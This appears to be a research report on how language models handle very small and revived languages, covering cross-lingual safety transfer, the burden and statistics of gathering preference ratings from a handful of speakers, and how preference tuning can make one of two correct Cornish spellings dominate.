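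The figure was less than 10 percent in nearly every case, and in Hausa it was close to zero and often slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 percent. Native speakers had corrected the translations, so bad wording probably doesn't explain the low figures. But Oppong and colleagues measured internal signals, not replies, and a model might refuse in some way that their method doesn't detect.

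*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, found that safety training mainly helps in languages that are well represented in pretraining. In *IndicSafe* (2026), Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave ten models 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, on subjects such as caste, religion and health. The safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Results also differ between models. In *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025) had a judging model score answers out of five for preventing harm. GPT-5 averaged 4.73 across languages and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.98. The study was small, and both models now have successors.

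### What this implies for a language with ten speakers

All these languages have far more speakers than the ones this report is about. Bodo has well over a million, at least 2,000 times the number of advanced Cornish speakers. The smallest language in *Skill Issue* (2026), which tests whether models' skills hold up across languages, is Scottish Gaelic, with about 60,000 speakers.

Tests of 2026 models in smaller languages mostly measure whether a model can write the language at all. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested five models in 203 languages: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. OpenAI and Anthropic have already replaced theirs. The researchers told the models they could decline a task they could not do reliably. The models still attempted most tasks more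 than 94 percent of the time, and much of what they produced was wrong. In longer writing, the models differed most in the languages with the least text.

So a model would probably answer a question in a language with ten speakers, whether or not it could answer well. The quality of the answer would depend more on how much text the language has than on how many people speak it. Latin has no native speakers but an enormous written record, while Bodo has over a million speakers but little text online. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested what three models knew about the grammar of more than 2,600 languages, and found that accuracy was low overall and rose with the amount of digital material. A model could easily do better in a language with ten speakers and many dictionaries and stories than in one with 10,000 speakers and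 nothing written down.

The model's moral outlook would most likely come from larger languages, and shift less with the prompt than it does in Hindi, because there would be little local text to influence it. The model would probably also reason in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini failed to reason in Chinese even when Li and colleagues told them to, so a model seems unlikely to reason in Manx. If the language of reasoning matters more than the language of the question, as it did for English and Chinese, the verdict should stay close to the English one. This inference rests on one pair of very large languages and assumes that the model understands the question.

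Values may also carry over from languages other than English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* predicts that closely related languages share more of a model's internal space, especially when it is unclear which language a text is in. A model might treat a Cornish question partly as Welsh and apply what it learned from Welsh text, including values.

It is safest to assume that conduct rules may not carry over. A small reward model like those in the RELIC study was already close to guessing in Bodo, so it could hardly do much worse on average in a language with ten speakers. These results don't show how often a current chat model would refuse a harmful request in Myaamia, or whether it would be harsher or more lenient than in English. The leniency in Chinese doesn't help predict this, because its cause is uncertain.

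Better models could fix the conduct problem but make the outlook problem harder to see. In Jain and Chopra's study, the larger Aya model had smaller gaps between languages than the smaller one. A future model that reads Myaamia well should refuse harmful requests in Myaamia because it learned to refuse them in English. The same transfer from English would shape its answer if someone asked whether a new Myaamia word is worth making. The answer would have an English outlook, and its Myaamia would be too good for errors to put the reader on guard.

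## Preference data when only a handful of people can give it

The most direct way to replace an outlook that came from English would be to ask people who read the small language which answers they prefer, and to train the model on their choices. A developer collecting English ratings can hire thousands of people and replace any of them. In a language with five speakers, each rater is a fifth of everyone who could answer, so the developer has to be much clearer about what a rating means and what burden it places on the person who gives it.

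### What a rating records

Suppose an elder reads two answers to a question about baking soda in her own language and picks answer A. The preference data will record her choice but not her reason. She may think that A's noun is well formed and B's is not, which is a judgement of correctness that another speaker could show to be wrong by pointing to an old text. Or she may have a preference that nobody can prove mistaken, such as liking A better today because it is shorter or sounds like her aunt.

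The speaker's choice might also express a considered value, a view she would still hold after thinking it over and hearing objections. For example, she might believe that her people should make new words rather than borrow English ones. Or she may be casting a vote, knowing that the community is choosing a word and accepting the result even if she loses.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three uses of ratings. Raters can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority over how the model behaves. Each use calls for different raters and different checks, but developers seldom state which one they want. For its InstructGPT models of 2022, OpenAI screened raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. That is reasonable if raters are there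 to apply the researchers' standards, but it makes no sense for an elder consulted because nobody at the company knows the language.

Coyne recommends splitting a rating into separate questions and handling each by its own rules. The elder could say whether the noun is well formed and, separately, whether she would want a child to get this answer.

### Three speakers against two

Suppose that a language has five speakers, and three of them prefer form A to form B. If the five were a random sample from a much larger population, a statistician could estimate A's support in that population with the Wilson interval:

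(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who prefer A (0.6), n is the number of people asked (5), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is 0.557 ± 0.326, or about 23 to 88 percent, so the sample is compatible with a large majority for either A or B. If 600 people out of 1,000 had preferred A, the interval would run from about 57 to 63 percent.

If a language has only five speakers and all five are asked, the result has no sampling error. If three of them prefer response A, its support among speakers is exactly 60 percent.

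Even a count of every speaker's preferences can change if people change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and were least consistent when they had found one answer only slightly better. If five speakers preferred answer A to answer B by three to two, and each had a 68 percent chance of repeating their choice, independently of the others, A would win a second vote only about 57 percent of the time. An elder's judgment of a word form is probably more consistent than the choices in this study.

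A death can also change the result. The last column below gives the score gap a reward model would learn from each count under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Speakers counted | For A | For B | A's share | Score gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 | 2 | 60% | 0.41 |
| After an A supporter dies | 2 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| After a B supporter dies | 3 | 1 | 75% | 1.10 |

When one speaker dies, A's lead either disappears or nearly triples, depending on which option that speaker preferred, although no living speaker has changed their mind. The developer has good reason to keep the dead speaker's rating if it records correct usage, because it is still equally good evidence. Manx learners, for example, still listen to recordings of Ned Maddrell. Keeping the rating as a vote is harder to defend, since most communities count only the votes of living members.

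The heritage community may also include hundreds or thousands of people who do not speak the language. Letting five speakers decide for them, and for descendants not yet born, needs a justification. Coyne argues that raters can have some authority if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. Five elderly speakers are not representative of their heritage community. Their knowledge of the language is a strong reason to follow them on whether a noun is well formed, but a much weaker reason to follow them on whether a model should encourage people to coin new words.

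### What the ratings would cost an elder

A few thousand comparisons is a small preference dataset, but it is a lot of work for one person. The time per comparison varies widely by task. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), raters took about 57 seconds to make a simple judgement, not counting long pauses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), the questions were difficult and the answers long, and raters took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. At these speeds, 3,000 comparisons would take between 47 and 349 hours. An elder who worked for an hour every weekday would finish in about ten weeks at the faster speed and sixteen months at the slower one. If she learned the language by ear and does not read it easily, someone might have to read every answer aloud, which would take longer.

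A large AI company could easily afford this work. A large Meta project paid its raters $28 to $90 an hour, and at those rates the whole job would cost between about $1,300 and $31,000. But the elder may have few working hours left, and other people want them. Baird estimates that only about nine people know enough Wampanoag to teach it. If one of them spent 349 hours rating software, students would lose those hours of teaching, including children who could pass the language on.

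Some of the work of collecting preferences could serve both developers and communities. The raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* also explained their choices aloud, which brought the total time to about six minutes per item. The extra time is expensive for a developer, but a recording of an elder explaining why a sentence sounds wrong could be worth more to a community than her rating, especially if she explains it in the endangered language.

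It is hard to predict how tired an elder would get rating 3,000 pairs, because people in studies rarely rate that many. The seven raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) showed no sign of rushing, but each compared only 60 pairs of short stories, at a median of 5.2 minutes a pair. Large projects can also throw out careless work, while a project with five raters could hardly do without one of them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks and other problems.

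### One family, one teacher and no anonymity

Five people may not give five independent opinions. If three of them prefer answer A but are sisters who grew up in the same house, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. In a revived language, many speakers may have learned from the same teacher. If all of Jessie Little Doe Baird's students preferred the same Wampanoag form, that might only show what she had taught them. And if one elder supplies 2,000 of the 3,000 comparisons, the reward model will mostly learn her taste unless the developer gives each of her ratings less weight.

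To correct for bias in the ratings, the developer needs to know who gave each one, who their relatives are and who taught them. In a language with five speakers, such records cannot be anonymous, since an age and a village are enough to identify someone. Even without those details, neighbours may recognise a speaker from the forms she prefers. Published totals can reveal a preference too, because if the count for forms A and B goes from 3–2 to 2–2 after a speaker dies, anyone who knows of the death can tell that the speaker preferred A. Speakers who expect to be identified may also avoid contradicting a respected elder.

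Methods that protect people in larger languages don't work as well in very small ones. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, describes a compromise in which the country's writers contribute book manuscripts for AI training, but the compilers cut the text into fragments of about 500 words, shuffle them and leave out the authors' names by default, so that a model cannot imitate a particular named author. This works because Iceland has many authors, whereas if only two people write in a language, readers will recognize each one's style.

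### Offering raters a real choice

A rater can only choose between the answers a developer offers, and those answers may all express the same values. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, such as traditional and secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country.

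The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. The models' English answers were nearly all on the secular and individualist side, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

Ordinary preference data is less informative than it looks because the answers people choose between are often too similar. When somebody writes to a chat model about a bereavement, one reader might prefer an answer that draws on religious faith and another a secular one. If every answer on offer is secular, both have to pick a secular answer, and the developer learns nothing about how they differ. When Zhang and colleagues had models write sets of four answers in the usual way, independently of each other, an average of only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer.

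The researchers' remedy is to ask one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 percent. Fine-tuning on such sets also moved models toward whichever values the researchers chose, while fine-tuning on ordinary sets had little effect. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, GPT-4o picked the preferred answers and judged the results.

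Zhang and colleagues used this sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, all of them major. The median rater made 67 comparisons, so an elder who made 3,000 would do about 45 times as much.

Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, found that a limited number of ratings is more useful when developers collect them on fewer, better and more varied answers. For a language with five speakers, how developers select those answers matters more than the dataset. Selecting them this way takes developers almost no extra effort, and it could save an elder from spending months choosing between answers that differ only in wording.

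The method works less well for norms about how the language is used. A model can vary the values in its answers on request because its English training data describes those values, but it may be unable to produce a word form that was not in its training data. The elder would therefore need a way to reject all four answers and give her own. Since people within each country varied so much, the five speakers probably disagree about values too, so one elder's ratings should not be treated as everyone's.

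### Making 500 ratings go further

Several teams have tried to get more training data out of each rating. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A model then rewrote the disliked passages, and each rewrite gave another pair of better and worse answers. This produced about ten pairs per comparison for only 9 percent more time, so an elder could produce 3,000 pairs in about 36 hours. But the method requires a model that can repair a bad sentence in her language, and a developer who had one would have less need of her ratings.

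Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, tried to get much more training data from 500 ratings. They ran the chosen and rejected answers through a language model and recorded its internal representations around the middle layers. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on these representations to recognise the kind of answer that raters choose. They used the probe to label up to 50,000 pairs that they treated as unrated, and tuned the model on those labels.

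With 500 ratings per model, tuning with a probe worked better than tuning directly on the ratings for four of the five models tested. For Qwen 3 14B, the largest, a judging model rated the probe-tuned version better in 47 percent of comparisons and the directly tuned one better in 29 percent, and the rest were ties. Direct tuning overtook the probe once it had between 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. An elder could rate 500 pairs in 8 to 58 hours, which is a much more reasonable request.

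It's uncertain whether this would work in her language. Galatolo and Beloucif ran this comparison on English ratings, relied mostly on a model to judge the results, and tested no endangered language. The method also needs tens of thousands of unrated pairs, which a model would have to write. If the model writes gibberish in the language, the probe will have no good answers to pick. On the English data, the probe agreed with the human ratings about 60 percent of the time, which is respectable given that people agreed with each other only about 63 percent of the time. At that rate, though, roughly 20,000 of 50,000 labels would be wrong. Any quirk in the elder's 500 ratings would also spread to the labels, and tuning might magnify it.

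Galatolo and Beloucif found a reason to doubt that a chat model could do the rating in place of people. In data from raters of varied backgrounds, untuned models internally represented chosen and rejected answers differently, but the difference mostly disappeared in the standard tuned versions. Tuning on mainstream preferences may make a model worse at recognising other people's preferences.

Models can also misjudge fluency. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), three native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, rated texts from several models on a scale with a maximum of five. They gave YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B 3.82 for quality of language and gave 2.33 to a version of the much older GPT-2, but AI judges rated GPT-2 slightly higher.

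### Forty Icelandic volunteers and thirty Livonian speakers

The best-known attempt to tune a leading model with a small community's ratings was for Icelandic, though Icelandic has about 350,000 speakers and years of government funding for language technology. In 2023, the language technology company Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers to work on OpenAI's GPT-4. For each request, GPT-4 wrote four answers, and a volunteer picked the best one and edited it into an ideal reply.

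According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, preference tuning GPT-4 gets results from just 100 examples, whereas earlier fine-tuning of GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples was disappointing. The comparison is misleading because GPT-4 was already much better at Icelandic than its predecessors, which probably explains more of the difference than the ratings do. After one round of tuning, an answer about babies napping outdoors in prams still contained several grammatical errors.

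Miðeind announced in November 2023 that GPT-4's knowledge of Icelandic had improved. Iceland also supplied text on a much larger scale, making more than 4 billion words available to OpenAI by September 2024. OpenAI used Icelandic text from GPT-4 Turbo onward. It has replaced GPT-4 several times since, and neither OpenAI nor Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs has published a figure for how much the volunteers' ratings contributed. The ministry doubts that the leading models can adequately support every language.

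*SAGA* (2026), a more recent Icelandic experiment, used no human raters during training. It rewarded a model for sentences that passed a parser, a program that analyses grammar. Native speakers preferred the resulting model's text in 80 percent of comparisons. The method makes good use of scarce speakers because they only have to check the result, but it requires a reliable parser, which few very small languages have.

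Even some very large languages have little preference data. Indonesian has over 200 million speakers, but *INDOPREF* (2025), which Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues describe as its first fully human-written preference dataset, contains 522 requests and 4,099 comparisons from a limited and fairly similar group of raters. *MENLO* (2025) measures how native-like models' answers sound in 47 language varieties, but human raters checked its tuned model in only ten of the larger ones, where qualified native speakers could reliably be found.

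No preference dataset appears to have been published for any language with fewer than 1,000 speakers. The closest equivalent is a study of Livonian, a relative of Estonian that has no native speakers and about 30 people who can hold a conversation in it. In *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages*, Purason, Kuulmets and Fishel (2024) adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Livonian and two larger languages, and asked speakers to score answers out of five for helpfulness and naturalness. They avoided questions that needed expert knowledge because raters who had it would have been almost impossible to find. Speakers rated the adapted models' Livonian answers as more natural than those of GPT-3.5, which was then free to use in ChatGPT, and about as helpful.

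The researchers collected no personal data from the raters. This was considerate in such a small community, but it means nobody can check whether one family or one teacher's students gave most of the Livonian scores. The scores also came too late to influence the models, which had learned to answer in Livonian from machine-translated examples.

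## How a model can fix one usage as the correct one

Asking speakers which of two answers is better assumes that one of them is better. An English rater who doubts a word can check what native speakers say, but in a revived language, people often disagree about what makes a word correct. A model trained on their ratings will still tend to settle on one form and repeat it, and learners may think it is the only correct one.

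### What makes a usage correct without native speakers

Suppose two Cornish speakers disagree about whether to write *penn* or *pedn* for "head". They could ask how people talked when Cornish was an everyday language. They could look at the surviving texts, though most of those from the Middle Ages are religious drama, which leaves out a great deal of ordinary talk. They could ask what new speakers write today. Or they could use the online dictionary of Akademi Kernewek, the body that Cornwall Council recognises as responsible for setting standards in the language.

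The American philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known defence of going by what people do now. In *Convention* (1969), he described a convention as a regularity, such as driving on the left, that people keep to because they expect others to, where another regularity would have worked just as well. He later argued that a population speaks a language when its members have a convention of trying to say what is true in it and trusting each other to do the same. This account doesn't require native speakers. It is enough for five new speakers to all use *penn* for "head" and expect the others to understand it that way.

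But new speakers don't usually treat their own habits as the final standard of correctness. If a Wampanoag class found a land deed showing that they had misunderstood a word, they would probably say they had been making a mistake. On Lewis's account, they had been correctly speaking a slightly different language. A defender of Lewis could reply that the class also has a convention of deferring to old documents. That seems right, but then correctness depends on documents that don't cover every case.

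The philosopher Saul Kripke described this kind of gap in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 for anything else. All her past answers fit both, and Kripke argued that nothing in her mind determines which she meant either. People reviving Cornish have a similar problem. Late Cornish texts have *pedn* for the older *penn*, and *radn* for *rann* ("part"). The rule could be to write *dn* wherever older Cornish had a stressed *nn*, or to do so only in words that people used before 1800. Both rules fit these examples, but they give different spellings for a word borrowed last year.

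Kripke read Wittgenstein as answering that a community settles such cases by accepting some uses and correcting others. Simon Blackburn objected in 1984 that the community's past agreement is also a finite list of examples, so the sceptic can ask the same question about it. The answer also works badly for tiny groups, because if correctness depends on other people's corrections, the last speaker of a language could never use a word wrongly.

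Past speakers of Myaamia had no word for baking soda, so their usage and the old dictionaries can show only whether a newly coined noun for it has sounds and endings the language allows. On Lewis's account, the noun is neither correct nor incorrect when it is coined, and becomes correct if Miami people adopt it.

Akademi Kernewek, the Cornish language body, consults the public before making a new word official, rather than ruling at once. Its terminology panel researches the word, and its board reviews it. The dictionary then lists the word as a "proposed term" for at least a year while anyone can comment. The Akademi can make the word official only after considering the comments.

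A new word has to be well formed, which the records can help to show, and its users have to accept it. A model could coin a well-formed noun, but if it gives the noun to the cook without mentioning that it is new, it presents a proposal as established usage.

### Generating a pidgin that nobody speaks

Russenorsk is a pidgin, a simplified mixed language, that Russian and Norwegian traders used in the Arctic until the early 20th century. It has no new speakers or language academy to decide whether a word is correct. In *Smotrom tvoja på ander drogoj verden! Resurrecting Dead Pidgin with Generative Models*, Tikhonov, Bykova and colleagues (2025) compiled a dictionary of 691 entries from Wiktionary and a book on the pidgin. They had two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (both since superseded), propose rules of grammar and word formation. Then they had a model write new Russenorsk, including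 a folk tale about an old man and a talking tree. They instructed it to use known words where it could and avoid inventing new ones.

The researchers call this approach "not strictly falsifiable" and write that the output could hardly be called a translation in the usual sense. The output can only be judged against the traders' own practice, and the researchers had already given the model most of the surviving evidence of that practice.

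Their one numerical test shows the difficulty. They had Claude translate 35 recorded sentences and scored the results on chrF, which measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with the recorded original. From Russian into Russenorsk, Claude scored 67.7 when given the dictionary, the proposed rules and a set of example sentences, and 29.2 without the examples. Norwegian versions of the sentences, with no attempt at Russenorsk, scored 17.8. The examples came largely from the same sources as the test, and the researchers concluded that the model often copied or lightly reworded them.

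Some of the output can still be shown to be wrong. Russenorsk verbs typically end in *-om*, and the folk tale uses *sprækom* for speaking. The paper's conclusion ends with three sentences, apparently meant as Russenorsk, that have no verb in *-om* and use the Norwegian *snakke* instead of *sprækom*. They are close to plain Norwegian, and anyone with the dictionary could object to them.

Objecting is much harder when a model keeps choosing one of several forms that the traders really used. They said "not" with either the Russian *njet* or the Norwegian *ikke*, often interchangeably. They also put synonyms side by side to make sure they were understood, as in *korosjo dobra*, "good good". The generated tale uses *njet* three times and never uses *ikke*, and neither model listed the doubling of synonyms among its rules. Three uses are weak evidence, and a real trader might have told the story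 the same way. But if generated stories came to outnumber the surviving texts, *njet* would look like the rule.

### Two correct spellings of Cornish

Cornish also has rival forms, but it has living speakers who can argue about them. Some revivalists base their Cornish on the Middle Cornish of roughly the 13th to 16th centuries, and others on the Late Cornish of the 17th and 18th. Revivalists have also devised several spelling systems, including Unified Cornish, Kernewek Kemmyn and Modern Cornish.

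Debate over Cornish spelling had gone on for more than twenty years when the UK government recognised the language under a European charter in 2003. *Standardising Cornish* describes how government support brought a demand for measurable results, which created pressure for a single spelling. A six-year, usually heated debate followed, and every side eventually made concessions. According to *The orthography of revived Cornish as an attempt at pluricentricity* (2020), officials had first intended a "single written form", but no compromise could please everyone, so the Standard Written Form of 2008 has two main forms.

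*SWF Specification* (Bock and Bruch, 2021) explains how the standard works. The two groups share a spelling where one can serve them both. For example, everyone writes *keus* for "cheese" and pronounces the vowel in their own way. Where the pronunciations are too far apart, the standard has two spellings of equal status, such as *penn* and *pedn*, *chi* and *chei* ("house"), or *kerensa* and *kerenja* ("love"). Writers may also use some older spellings, such as *coos* for *koos* ("wood"). Examiners must accept these, but official documents and beginners' textbooks don't use them.

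*Penn* and *pedn* are both correct by any of the four tests. People used both in the past, both are in the old texts, new speakers write both today, and the standard allows both. A model that always wrote *penn* would not be making a mistake in any single sentence, but *pedn*, one of the two main forms, would vanish from its output. Raters who compare answers two at a time would probably not notice, because the loss shows only across many answers.

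Middle Cornish and Late Cornish forms have equal status on paper, but more people use the Middle Cornish ones. As a result, Late Cornish forms have become less visible, and many people believe they are secondary. Chat models did not contribute to this, but tuning could speed it up.

### How a 60 percent preference becomes 98 percent

Suppose raters compare pairs of Cornish answers that differ only in spelling, and 60 percent choose *penn* while 40 percent choose *pedn*. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model should learn a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Five speakers who split three to two would produce the same gap.

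When the developer then tunes the chat model on these scores, a number called β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version. If the training works perfectly, the tuned model produces each answer y with a probability given by

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π(y) is the probability after tuning, π_ref(y) is the probability before it, and r(y) is the score. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the expression for *penn* by the one for *pedn* gives the odds between them:

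π(penn)/π(pedn) = [π_ref(penn)/π_ref(pedn)] · exp(0.405/β)

If the model started out writing both equally often, the term in square brackets is 1. At β = 0.1, the odds are then exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, and the model writes *penn* about 98 percent of the time. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies the score gap by ten, so a mild preference becomes a nearly fixed rule.

The table shows how the result depends on β and on how often the model wrote *penn* before tuning.

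| β | Share of *penn*, starting from 50% | Share of *penn*, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, raters don't much care which of two synonyms a sentence uses. The tuned model should then keep using both, but the formula predicts that it will choose one nearly all the time.

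Developers can't solve this just by raising β. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a high β keeps the model close to its earlier version, which is less well aligned with what people want. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) includes a theorem showing that, without the penalty that β controls, the model would always produce the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

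The 98 percent figure assumes that spelling affects how raters score answers. Real answers differ in much more than spelling, and if raters hardly notice it, the score gap will be close to zero and tuning will leave the mix of forms roughly as it was. The figure also assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum, but developers often stop earlier. Finally, it assumes that the request gives no hint about which form the user wants, but someone who writes in Late Cornish may well get Late Cornish back.

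The reward model may also be wrong about what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of answers, such as length and list formatting, had an average correlation of 0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. A reward model could similarly exaggerate the raters' preference for *penn*, or miss it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) found that with a perfect reward model and β = 0.1, any preference above 70 percent becomes more than 99 percent. But it adds that β may partly compensate for errors in an imperfect reward model, in which case β would distort the result much less.

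Exaggerating a majority can be useful when the minority answered by mistake. Raters in one well-known English dataset disagreed 37 percent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of this was random error. If three Cornish speakers choose a correctly spelled word and two choose a misspelling by accident, the model should use the correct spelling nearly every time. But because preference data leaves out the raters' reasons, three votes for *penn* and two for *pedn* would look the same.

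Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which has separate settings for how varied the output is and how close the model stays to its earlier version. If the variety setting is at its proportional value and the model starts out equally likely to produce either of two options, a 60:40 preference would produce a 60:40 mix. They got the best results somewhere between that setting and ordinary tuning, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far. Their experiments used Mistral 7B, an old and small model, and none tested rival spellings.

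### Evidence that tuning narrows variety

Experiments mostly support the prediction that preference tuning makes answers less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on sample replies preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. After preference tuning, between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in a test of truthfulness each got answers from a model that all had essentially the same meaning. That is not necessarily bad, since a factual question may have only one good answer. The measure compares meanings, so it would miss a change from *pedn* to *penn*.

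*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) comes closer to the Cornish problem because it measured how well a model covers the range of things people write. The researchers trained only on human-written responses and gave more weight to those that people preferred. In all four settings, the model became worse at predicting other human-written responses. When they shuffled those weights at random among the responses, the model lost at least as much coverage. The loss therefore seems to come from weighting responses unequally, so choosing raters with better taste wouldn't prevent it.

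Raters also tend to favour what is already common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that, when two answers are equally correct, people tend to prefer the one an untuned model was more likely to write. Collecting more ratings does not remove this bias. In Cornish, the bias would probably favour the Middle forms, which most users see more often.

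The same study has the best evidence that the narrowing is avoidable. Some of the tested models produced more varied text than the human writing they were supposed to match, and further fine-tuning on sample texts brought models closer to the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. A developer could therefore restore some Late Cornish by fine-tuning on a suitable mix of texts, provided that enough Late Cornish text exists and its writers agree.

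Languages with few raters may be at greater risk, because developers will be tempted to generate more labels from the few ratings they have. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, adapted models to new kinds of text using labels that a model had produced. The models lost much less performance on the new text, but their output became much more uniform. Training a probe on an elder's 500 ratings and using it to label 50,000 pairs could similarly make a model's output more uniform.

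No published study appears to have counted rival spellings or dialect forms before and after tuning in a language as small as Cornish. A researcher could do this simply by asking a model for a few thousand Cornish sentences before and after preference tuning and counting how often it writes *penn* and *pedn*.

The evidence for te reo is expert judgement rather than measurement. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Guidelines for the best-practice use of generative artificial intelligence in research*, published in June 2025, state that most tools that generate te reo can answer as if from a Māori perspective, but that the majority lack nuance, dialect and the perspectives of particular iwi, or tribes. The Māori version, *Ko ngā aratohu mō te mahinga pai rawa o te atamai hangahanga*, specifically lists *reo ā-iwi*, tribal language, among what is missing. The guidelines don't name the tools or describe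 any tests of them, and newer models may do better. They also don't attribute these gaps to tuning, and a model could lack a dialect simply because its training data contained little of it.

Teachers were also reducing variation in te reo long before chat models existed. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that textbooks often teach a single "standard" te reo, although each iwi has its own accents and idioms. If the "ChatGPT reo" that worries Waikato researchers does spread, some of its uniformity will have come from the way te reo was already taught.

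### Learners and the next model

A preference for one form can grow once learners start copying a model. More than 200 adults attend Cornish classes each year, according to the council's draft *Cornish Language Strategy 2026-2036*, and there are only about 500 advanced speakers. A few years of learners could therefore change what most Cornish users write. A beginner who sees only *penn* has no reason to ask about *pedn*, and may later correct somebody who writes it.

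The model's output can also become training data. The council's strategy records just over 600 Cornish translations a year, which a chat model could match in an afternoon. Suppose half of all Cornish text online comes from a model that writes *penn* 98 percent of the time, and the other half comes from people who write it 60 percent of the time. *Penn* will then make up 79 percent of uses. If the next model starts from that mix and its raters still prefer *penn* by 60 to 40, the formula gives *penn* a share of about 99.5 percent.

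This loop would be harder to stop than the one that spread invented words through small Wikipedia editions. A filter or a careful volunteer can remove pages of bad Greenlandic, but would have no reason to remove these Cornish pages, because they would all be correct.

Something similar can happen without computers. Tikhonov and colleagues cite a suggestion that some Russenorsk words became the only common terms through a founder effect, because one group of traders happened to use them more when they first made contact. A chat model could have this effect on a whole generation of learners at once. On Lewis's account, if everyone came to write *penn* and expected others to do so, *penn* would be the convention and therefore correct, even though it had spread through an accident of training.

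### The case for a standard

Not every loss of variety is harmful. Cornish has few people to write textbooks and could hardly support a full set in every spelling. Schools need to know which spellings to mark as correct, and sign-makers need to know which to use on bilingual street signs, of which Cornwall has 3,651. According to the council's strategy, the Standard Written Form brought a period of stability in which people could concentrate on using the language more. Beginners in particular are probably better off with a model that spells consistently than with one that switches between *chi* and *chei*.

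Revivalists have also been choosing standards for a century. Robert Morton Nance devised Unified Cornish in the 1920s, long before computers could have made Cornish uniform. Even supporters of variety accept that a standard is useful. In its *Publication Orthographies Policy* (2026), Kowethas Yeth Kernewek supports the Standard Written Form as common ground and acknowledges that it has made signs and public education easier. But the society will consider publishing a work in any spelling, as long as somebody can proofread it, and it labels the spelling on the cover and inside every book.

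In te reo, too, one institution can work on both a standard and a dialect. The University of Auckland's *Ambitious new plan for te reo Māori at University* includes a dictionary of the northern dialect and speech technology that recognises pronunciation mistakes. Whether the projects support each other will depend on whether the software counts northern pronunciations as mistakes.

### Does it matter that nobody chose the model's standard?

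The fact that nobody chose a model's standard is, by itself, a weak objection to it. Clerks and printers did much to settle English spelling without a vote, and conventions in Lewis's sense don't need anyone to agree to them. Even the Cornish standard was not entirely a free choice. *Standardising Cornish* concludes that the push for a standard emerged during planning rather than being an explicit policy, and that expediency prevailed over ideology.

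People at the company chose the model's standard indirectly when they set β, hired the raters and decided which Cornish text to include. They probably never thought about *penn* and *pedn*, but their decisions determined which one learners would see.

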